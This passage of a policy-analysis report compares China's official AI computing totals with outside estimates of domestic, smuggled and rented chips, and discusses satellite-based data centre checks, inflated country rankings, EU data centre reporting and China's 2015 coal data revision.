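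Other figures suggest that the coverage or definitions changed. China's eight national computing hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025, 80.8% of it for AI, according to data administration figures in People's Posts and Telecommunications News. That makes about 174 EFLOPS of AI computing, or 23% of the national total of 748. In December, the head of the data administration put the hubs' share at 80%, as Gao reported, which would be about 1,270 EFLOPS. If both figures were on the same basis, AI computing outside the hubs would have shrunk from 574 to 318 EFLOPS during a building boom. The earlier figure may have covered only certain clusters within the hubs or measured computing at a different numerical precision.

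The reported number of racks rose by 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and by 27% in the second half, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. The ministry described the 10.85 million as racks in computing centres, while the data administration described the 13.73 million as racks in computing facilities, which may be a wider category.

Most of the doubling was probably real growth, and the rest came from wider coverage. On the assumptions above, outsiders would have counted about 1.2 million H100e in mid-2025, when the official total was equivalent to 0.8 million, or 66% of the outside count. By the end of the year, that share had risen to 88%. The share would rise this way if the official total was catching up with chips already in the country.

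### Which chips are in the total?

The official total almost certainly includes **idle chips**, since it measures capacity. CCTV News reported that 71.4% of rack capacity was in use in June 2026, but this probably means that the racks held equipment, which could still have been idle. The think tank CAICT acknowledged in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) that the use of AI computing centres varies widely, especially among those led by local governments. ChinaTalk also counts idle chips, so including them doesn't distort the comparison.

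**Planned chips** shouldn't be in the total, but some could be counted by mistake. The 2025 census collected data on facilities that were running, under construction or planned, so an accurate total depends on officials separating the three.

A census of data centres doesn't count consumer hardware in homes, such as gaming cards and phones. It might include gaming cards that a company has installed in a data centre, but ChinaTalk's estimates list only data centre chips.

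**Smuggled chips** may well be in the official total. The Shanghai notice mentions questions about how many chips a company has and what share are Chinese, but not about how it acquired them. A company would be reporting banned Nvidia chips to its own government in confidence, so Washington wouldn't see the form. Some companies may still have left them out. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's count for China falls to about 1.36 million H100e. The official figure of 1.6 million lies between ChinaTalk's counts with and without them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the official figure includes them.

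The official total of 1.6 million excludes chips rented abroad because the census covers facilities built in China. It should therefore be compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, not its better-known 2.8 million, which includes chips in other countries. Comparing it with the larger figure would wrongly suggest that Beijing was hiding 40% of its computing power.

### Could the agreement be chance?

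China's official computing total partly agrees with outside counts. ChinaTalk's wider range for chips inside China is 1.15 to 3.0 million H100e, so any official total from about 1,140 to 2,980 EFLOPS would have seemed to agree. An invented total, picked at random between a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate and five times it, with every doubling equally likely, would have landed in that range about 30% of the time. The agreement is useful evidence against a large exaggeration, but the 12% gap does not measure how accurate either figure is.

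ChinaTalk seems to have made its estimate separately from the government's count. It worked from sales, company reports and smuggling cases, and its article doesn't use the official total. A reader asked in the comments whether the government's figure of 1,590,000 PFLOPS would change the estimate.

The official total and the outside counts could still share some data. Gu reported that IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated China's AI computing at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024. The ministry's figure for the following quarter was 748 EFLOPS. If the ministry uses IDC's shipment data, as its think tank did for the older series, then both counts rely partly on market analysts' estimates of what manufacturers sold. But the ministry can't simply be following IDC's forecasts, because IDC and Inspur predicted 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025 and the official total was 53% higher.

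ChinaTalk also published a demand-side estimate by Nick Corvino, which works backwards from the computing power China would need to train its models and serve them to users. Like the supply-side count, it came to roughly 2.8 million H100e, including chips abroad. The two estimates use the same unit, but they were made independently and compared only after both were finished.

An invented example shows how the demand method works and why it is uncertain. Suppose a country's models process 100 trillion tokens a day and use 40 billion active parameters for each token. Running a trained model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so the daily total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take about 940,000 H100s running in FP16 at 10% utilisation, or half as many at 20%. A full estimate also has to include training, experiments and spare capacity for busy hours, and developers publish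 little about any of these.

A supply-side count can miss smuggled chips, while a demand-side count can miss chips that nobody uses. If many of China's AI computing centres are mostly idle, as Reuters' sources said, the demand-side estimate should be lower than the supply-side one unless its assumptions already allow for idle chips. ChinaTalk is confident that its total is right to within a factor of ten but would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. Even if both methods are sound, estimates this rough would rarely match, so their agreement at 2.8 million is partly luck.

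The demand-side estimate is also a weak check on the official total, because it combines chips in China with chips abroad. ChinaTalk's range for rented computing is 0.6 to 1.8 million H100e. Subtracting that from 2.8 million leaves 1.0 to 2.2 million inside China, which is consistent with the official 1.6 million but also with many other totals.

Updating the outside count of chip sales to June 2026 would be a stronger test. The ministry's total grew by 595 EFLOPS, or about 600,000 H100e, in the first half of 2026, which is two thirds of all the AI computing power ChinaTalk estimated China had ever made. If the updated count came to much less than 2.2 million H100e in China, that would suggest the ministry had widened its coverage again or some of the new capacity didn't exist.

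## How do outsiders estimate chips and rentals that nobody declares?

Outsiders start from known cases and guess how many remain hidden, and their totals for both smuggled and rented chips depend heavily on that guess. The most detailed estimate of smuggling is that 660,000 H100e had entered China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Central estimates for the chips Chinese firms rent abroad are around 700,000 to 1 million H100e, but nobody can rule out a figure several times higher.

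### Counting chips as they leave

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain outside China, and then someone in China has to buy it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates each step separately. The two estimates should match because they measure the same chips. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100e for chips leaving supply chains and about 700,000 H100e for chips sold inside China.

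The first estimate begins with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, mostly in indictments and newspaper investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of that:

- **Supermicro (141,000 H100e).** American prosecutors allege that employees of this server maker sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly puts only $510 million of them in China, but it also alleges that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.
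- **Megaspeed (111,000 H100e).** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in its data centres. The other 50,000 may be in China or somewhere Nvidia didn't look, so Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

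A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the chips in the smaller cases come to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI subtracts roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting, which leaves 153,000. Dividing that by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become public, gives the estimated total.

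| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled chips (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million for this end of the route. Varying only the detection rate produces almost the same range.

There is little evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a specific number. The range is also unclear, since the main text gives 10 to 80% and a note gives 10 to 60%.

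A single detection rate also doesn't account for the difference between large and small schemes. If investigators find 80% of smuggling on the scale of Supermicro but only 10% of the rest, the same evidence gives a total of about 400,000 H100e, most of it from small schemes.

A new smuggling case should raise an estimate of the total only if it is larger than expected or suggests that the assumed detection rate was too high. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each server has eight. An estimate that assumes 75% of smuggling is still hidden already allows for cases like this.

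C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.3% of the value of the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations. C4ADS considers this total almost certainly an understatement because it counted only chips that the records mention explicitly.

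### Counting chips as they arrive

The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters supplied much of the evidence. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors claiming to sell banned chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops making the same claim. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

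For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 smuggled chips a year. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which raises the total to 143,000. But the estimate for chips sold through dealers ranges from 8,000, using the low ends of both ranges, to 1.8 million, using the high ends.

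The combined estimate of 660,000 H100e is closer to the higher median, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the lower one. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two simulations, and both have a long tail of very high values, which raises the combined median. Suppose two methods each give 200, 500 or 2,000 with equal probability. The median of each is 500, but the median of their average is 1,100, because one high draw is enough to pull the average up.

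Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are mostly independent, but the methods share some evidence. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, and the $1 billion of chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in 2025 may include some of the Supermicro servers. The range should therefore probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Do other estimates confirm it?

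CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated chip smuggling for 2024, and ChinaTalk did so for 2025. The table gives their median estimates, as reported by Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The three medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its range for the number of dealers in 2024, and most of its assumptions about their sales, from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

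The Supermicro case also affects both estimates for 2025. This one news story raised ChinaTalk's median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about chip types. Epoch AI's chip count for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total in H100 equivalents (H100e) is 54% higher, because Epoch assumes that about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. One Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. ChinaTalk also counted each of CNAS's 2024 chips as one H100e, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were weaker A100s.

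Using Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 would raise the outside count of chips inside China from 1.8 million to about 2.0 million H100e. China's official total would then be about a fifth lower than that.

### Trade records that don't match

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. A legal shipment normally appears in both the exporting and the importing country's records, which together are called mirror trade data. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares these records for servers in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

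Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, because the seller has a reason to hide the shipment that the buyer may not share. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, while selling them is legal in China. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (October 2026) reported that the exporter had falsely declared the seized servers as electric components. If such a shipment got through, Malaysia's statistics would put it in the wrong category.

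$3.2 billion would buy 128,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, a price that several of the alleged cases imply, or about 180,000 at the lower price per H100e in the Supermicro case. That would be roughly a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. If China's records reflect black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times higher, the money would buy fewer chips. Adding these chips to the 660,000 could count some of them twice, because some may be the ones missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres.

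The gap could also have innocent causes. Countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, as the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* page does. But a 10% difference would only raise $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January can also shift totals between years, though this mostly cancels out over two years.

Differences in how customs offices record routes and products could matter much more. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a trader in Hong Kong, who sends it to Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's exports. The two countries may also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as computer parts.

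The server category is also broad. It can include machines without AI chips, and Nvidia could legally sell its H20 chip to China until April 2025, so the data are consistent with $3 billion of smuggling but don't prove it. It would help to check whether the gap opened after the United States tightened its controls, and whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong are large enough to account for it.

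A rise in imports is weaker evidence. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cited Taiwanese figures from a post on X that put Malaysia's GPU imports at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The rise led to speculation that Malaysia was passing chips on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and the chips may have stayed there and served Chinese customers legally.

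### Compute rented abroad

Renting is even harder to measure than smuggling because no chip crosses China's border. Outsiders may also be unable to tell from a model where its developer trained it. For example, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but a developer could have smuggled or rented the chips.

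ChinaTalk estimated about a million rented H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) by adding up known projects, including a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and sites that Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia. It then added ranges for data centres elsewhere, based on tender documents and news reports, and applied a multiplier for undiscovered access. That multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate for smuggling.

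Cloud companies know who their customers are but rarely tell outsiders. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served firms based in China, and none would say. Outsiders know even less about smaller providers. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring providers to verify and report their foreign customers' identities, but the proposal had not taken effect when ChinaTalk made its estimate.

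King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper limit on that amount by elimination. King started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that had come onto the market since 2022. King then subtracted chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out, which left 16 million, and those used by leading American AI developers, which left 11 million. After examining the remaining buyers, King estimated that about 9 million were available to rent.

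Chinese firms can't have rented all 9 million, since other customers use them too. King thinks the lower bound of 670,000, which comes from press reports of known rentals, is more likely to be close to the truth. That figure falls within ChinaTalk's range, but both estimates rely on press reports, so they could miss the same private contracts.

A new American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), may produce better data. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide significant compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule classifies a subsidiary by where its ultimate parent company is based.

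The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits, so the measure largely avoids the precision problem in EFLOPS totals. The threshold equals about 760 H100s and applies to linked data centres as a group. Spreading even 600,000 H100e across sites below that limit would take about 790 separate data centres, so the rule should cover most of the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate.

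Licence applications still wouldn't give a complete count. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Outsiders will also learn little unless the government publishes totals. It gave no estimate of rented compute when it announced the rule (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

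### Which country should count a rented chip?

Suppose an American cloud company owns a cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents in Malaysia, and a Chinese developer uses it to train models. Malaysia, the United States and China could each plausibly count the cluster as their own.

| Counting rule | Country that counts the cluster | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | Inspectors can visit, and each chip has one location | Misses what foreign customers can do with it |
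| Ownership | United States | Company accounts and sales records can help | The owner may have no say in which models customers train |
| Use | China | Comes closest to measuring what a developer can train | Customers can change every month |

China's official total is based on where chips are located, while the American rule is based on where their user is headquartered. If each country chose its own rule, some chips would be counted twice and others not at all. Malaysia could leave out the hypothetical cluster because its user is Chinese, and China could leave it out because it is in Malaysia. Both would have a reason to do so under a treaty that placed greater obligations on countries with more computing capacity.

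Counting chips by who uses them is best for judging which models China's developers could train this year. Counting them by location is better for judging what China could still use in a crisis, because the United States or Malaysia could cut off rented chips but not chips in Shenzhen. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e combines rented and domestic chips, which makes rented compute look as secure as compute inside the country.

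ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A reader objected that distance shouldn't prevent training. This seems right, because the chips that constantly exchange data during training are in the same cluster, and developers can move the training data there beforehand. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build models there, and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it was verifying the matter.

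### Replies from Nvidia and governments

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

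The admission is credible because it hurts Nvidia, but the accounts of the hearing don't include a number of smuggled chips. It is therefore more evidence that smuggling happens, which the indictments had already made hard to dispute, but it doesn't help to choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e. NPR reported that Huang also said Nvidia was learning about some of Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press, so Nvidia's knowledge and the outside estimates partly come from the same source.

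Nvidia has information that outsiders lack. Huang told senators that inspectors had the impression Megaspeed didn't want them to look at some boxes, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. He also described Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps locate chips. If Nvidia published how many chips the tool had found in China and how many it couldn't locate, outsiders could rely much less on an assumed detection rate.

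Malaysia is itself reviewing whether companies re-exported chips and broke local law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Its customs records could show whether the gap with China's figures comes from smuggling or from bookkeeping. But Malaysia has a booming data centre industry to protect, and about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects had reportedly already stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

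Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for its restricted chips. In the simplified calculation with a 25% detection rate, the smuggling estimate would fall from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100e if all 50,000 missing chips were found outside China. It would rise to about 790,000 if they were all confirmed to have gone to China.

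## Can satellite images and power data check announced data centres?

Satellite images can show whether a large data centre exists, whether it is running and roughly how much power its computers can draw. Estimates of that power are usually right to within a factor of 1.4. Estimating the number of chips from the power is harder because it depends on which chips are inside. The images can still expose claims that are many times too large, and a 2025 ranking of countries contained several such claims.

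### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses this. Its analysts recognise an AI data centre by the cooling units with fans on top, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans, measure them, and estimate how much heat they can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Two formulas then lead to a number of chips:

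IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other IT equipment)

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The second overhead covers memory, networking and ordinary processors, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for most servers without Nvidia chips. If a site has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1 kW each, every chip needs 1.74 kW in total, so the site can run about 57,000 of them. If the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4, the true number could be between about 41,000 and 80,000.

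Public documents sometimes confirm the first step, estimating cooling capacity. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW. Most checks are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, its predictions were 77% to 118% of that value, and it expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. However, it had adjusted its model to fit those reference sites, so errors at new sites may be larger.

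The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

American sites are easier to check because builders need permits, and many local governments publish them online. A data centre with diesel backup generators normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and capacity of the generators. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates from permits, images and company statements. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Permits are weaker evidence where the backup generators can't supply the whole site, which is increasingly common at the largest sites.

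Other researchers can't fully repeat this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies but doesn't publish it.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers and so probably don't hold powerful AI chips. An estimate from floor area alone would have missed this difference.

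Four buildings in the other two zones have enough dense cooling for 286 MW of IT power. In one image, water vapour seems to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, some fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. Epoch AI's analysts concluded from signs like these that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the three buildings have 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. The cooling equipment could support about 224 MW, but Epoch AI multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone, so part of this outside estimate depends on a declared figure. If all the racks were in use, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100e, or about 43,000 if only 40% were in use.

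Cottier and Bye count an Ascend 910C as about 0.76 H100e. If all the chips were 910Cs, 81,000 H100e would be about 107,000 chips, and 170 MW would give each one 1.6 kW. Cottier and Bye instead estimate about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910B, which lowers the average to 1.5 kW. Published figures for Huawei's systems imply roughly 1.4 kW for a 910C, which is reasonably close. This comparison checks only the assumed power per chip, because Epoch AI calculated the number of chips by dividing the site's power by that assumption. At 1.4 kW per chip, the site would have about 121,000 chips.

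Cottier and Bye also inferred the chip types, assuming that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. Their 90% range for the site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the images would have been consistent with an announcement of 100,000 H100e but not with one of 300,000.

They also compared Horinger with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2's IT power at 946 MW, less than six times Horinger's. The rest of the gap in computing capacity comes from the chips. The table adds two other American sites, using Epoch AI's estimates of their computing capacity.

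| Site | Operating IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | about 1,130,000 | 1,200 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-highest computing capacity. An outsider who knew Horinger's power and assumed its chips were as efficient as Colossus 2's would have estimated about 204,000 H100e, two and a half times too many. That error is much larger than the usual error in power estimates.

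### Chips and sites that the images miss

Satellite images can't show where a chip came from. If Huawei had put smuggled Nvidia chips in a data centre, the fans on the roof would look the same. Moving fans show that a building is running, but not how full it is or what the computers are doing.

Satellite images can help count chips by location but are little help in counting them by user, because the rental arrangements for any one site are often secret, as Epoch AI notes.

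Some sites are hard to find or measure. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Many other sites are below 100 MW, and together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

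That percentage comes from dividing the sites' computing capacity by Epoch AI's estimate of all chips sold, so the images don't independently confirm the world total. They are an even weaker check on China's national total, because Horinger, one of the country's largest AI sites, accounts for less than 4% of it.

An estimate can go out of date within months. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's computing power at 19,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026 and 81,000 in August. Someone who compared an August announcement with a March image could have wrongly accused Huawei of exaggerating fourfold.

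Epoch AI calculates its cost estimates by multiplying a site's power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so they add little to the power data. For Horinger this gives $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, more than twice the rough figure for Guizhou's data centres. The standard price is probably too high for a Chinese site with less efficient chips, so the estimate would be a poor check on an announced investment.

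### Announced data centres in national rankings

Governments and companies often announce data centres years before they open, and some are never finished. Counting planned data centres together with existing ones can therefore greatly overstate a country's capacity.

TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) ranked countries by total AI computing power, using 746 clusters from one of Epoch AI's datasets. It gave the United States 39.7 million H100e and the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million. The top ten countries add up to 79 million H100e, but only about 20 million had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

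The power figures are also too high. The Decoder (2026) reported an Epoch AI estimate in January that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW. The ranking lists a total of 35 GW for its ten countries, including 6.4 GW for the Emirates. The Emirates figure is nearly seven times the IT power of Colossus 2, and buildings on that scale would be hard to miss in satellite images.

TRG Datacenters probably counted planned clusters as if they were already running. The best evidence is its chip count for each country. The American and South Korean counts in the table come from Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site that republished the ranking.

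| Country | Total in the ranking (H100e) | Chips in the ranking | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 5.7 million | 7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 20,000 | about 250 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 million | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 0.4 million | 629,000 | 0.6 |

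Even if all 188,000 chips in the Emirates were Nvidia's B200s or B300s, at about 2.5 H100e each, they would come to only 470,000 H100e. The ratios are most likely impossible because some planned clusters have an announced power or performance but no chip count. Adding up each column would then include those clusters in the total power or performance but not in the number of chips.

If the Federal Reserve staff's totals for known machines in July 2025 are in FP16, they equal about 1.4 million H100e for the United States and 0.36 million for China. The ranking's figure for China is close to the staff's total, but its figure for the United States is 28 times higher. Planned clusters would also explain this difference if the list included many for the United States and few for China.

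Another reason China's total in the ranking is too low is that the list is missing most Chinese machines. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside the country is more than four times higher. The ranking put China seventh, behind India, because it compared other countries' plans with a fraction of what China already had.

Voronoi presented the totals as current holdings. To explain them, it wrote that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were turning oil income into digital strength, and that China's low total reflected older processors. It also converted 79 million H100e to "about 79 exaflops", which is a thousand times too low.

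Real announcements are large enough to cause this kind of error. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a South Korean national programme for 260,000 Blackwell chips and a Saudi project for up to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, and warns that an order for chips is not yet a working cluster. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the South Korean programme would come to about 650,000 H100e, an eighth of the country's total in the ranking. The Saudi project could come to 1.5 million or 3 million H100e, because people use names like GB300 both for a single AI chip and for a unit that contains two.

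Epoch AI includes a planned data centre in its database only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished, and it lists planned capacity separately from operating capacity. At Horinger, for example, Huawei is constructing a building that can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI expects this building to open in early 2028 and add about 37,000 H100e, after allowing for empty racks and the speed of the chips. Epoch AI leaves out an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

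### What data centres have to report

Governments can also require data centres to report what they have. In the EU, those with more than 500 kW of installed IT power must report data including their energy use, water use, floor area and waste heat. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that 770 data centres had reported in the first round, 35% of an estimated 2,199. It had no usable data from six of the 27 member states.

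The 35% isn't a compliance rate, because only about 600 of the 770 were above the threshold and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 are. Participation also varied widely between the countries with usable data, from 73% of the estimated total in Germany to 4% in Latvia. Some operators don't have all the data. More than half of the data centres that filed are colocation centres, which rent space and power to other companies, and those companies may keep information about their servers confidential.

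The Commission's consultants judged 76.8% of the filings reliable, meaning that their figures fell within plausible ranges. They calculated, for example, how many hours a data centre would have to run at full power to use the electricity it reported. A site with 1 MW of equipment that reported 10 GWh would need 10,000 hours, but a year has only 8,760. Almost a third of the filings failed this test. A false figure within the plausible range would have passed every test.

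Some of the errors were large enough to distort the averages. The data centres reported an average of 17 MW of installed IT power and 15.5 GWh of electricity for IT equipment, which would mean the equipment ran at full power for only about 900 hours a year. The medians, 1.3 MW and 5.4 GWh, imply a more plausible 4,200 hours. A few operators probably entered installed power in the wrong unit, which can raise the average far more than the median.

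An outside figure supports this. About 720 data centres with 17 MW each would total 12.3 GW. The European Data Centre Association, an industry group, counted 10.5 GW in all of Europe in 2023, according to DataCentreNews UK.

The second round of reporting had problems too. Confidentiality concerns compromised it, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), and data the Netherlands published showed that quality was still poor. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) describes a common rating scheme, proposed in September 2026, that is meant to make data centres' energy and water use easier to compare. The scheme wouldn't count their AI chips.

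Even complete and accurate EU filings would reveal little about AI computing. European Commission consultants noted that the scheme's measure of server capacity may not capture the performance of servers with GPUs. The American pilot surveys are also about energy use. China's 2025 census included a question on how many chips companies had, but the authorities keep individual answers confidential.

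The EU also publishes its data only as totals and averages for groups of data centres, so outsiders can't compare a filing with an image of the building. In the United States, they can compare a permit with an image when a local government posts the permit online, as Epoch AI did with the Google cooling towers in Omaha.

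## Why did China's coal figures rise by up to 17% in 2015?

The figures rose mainly because an economic census found coal use that China's yearly surveys had missed, much of it at small firms. The evidence for concealment is weak, although the government never explained the revision. The case is relevant to computing power figures because China compiles both totals largely from forms that companies fill in.

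### What changed

China's National Bureau of Statistics released the first revised figures in May 2015 and the details in an energy yearbook that August. They attracted little attention until November, shortly before governments met in Paris to negotiate a climate agreement. That month, *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks* (Buckley, 2015) reported in the *New York Times* that China had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had disclosed. *The Revision of China's Energy and Coal Consumption Data* (Mathews and Tan, 2015) shows that the figure for 2012 alone rose from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes. The extra 600 million tonnes equalled more than 70% of the coal the United States used in a year.

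Two months earlier, the US EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) had reported smaller increases. It said that coal consumption between 2000 and 2013 was up to 14% higher than China had previously stated, and production up to 7% higher.

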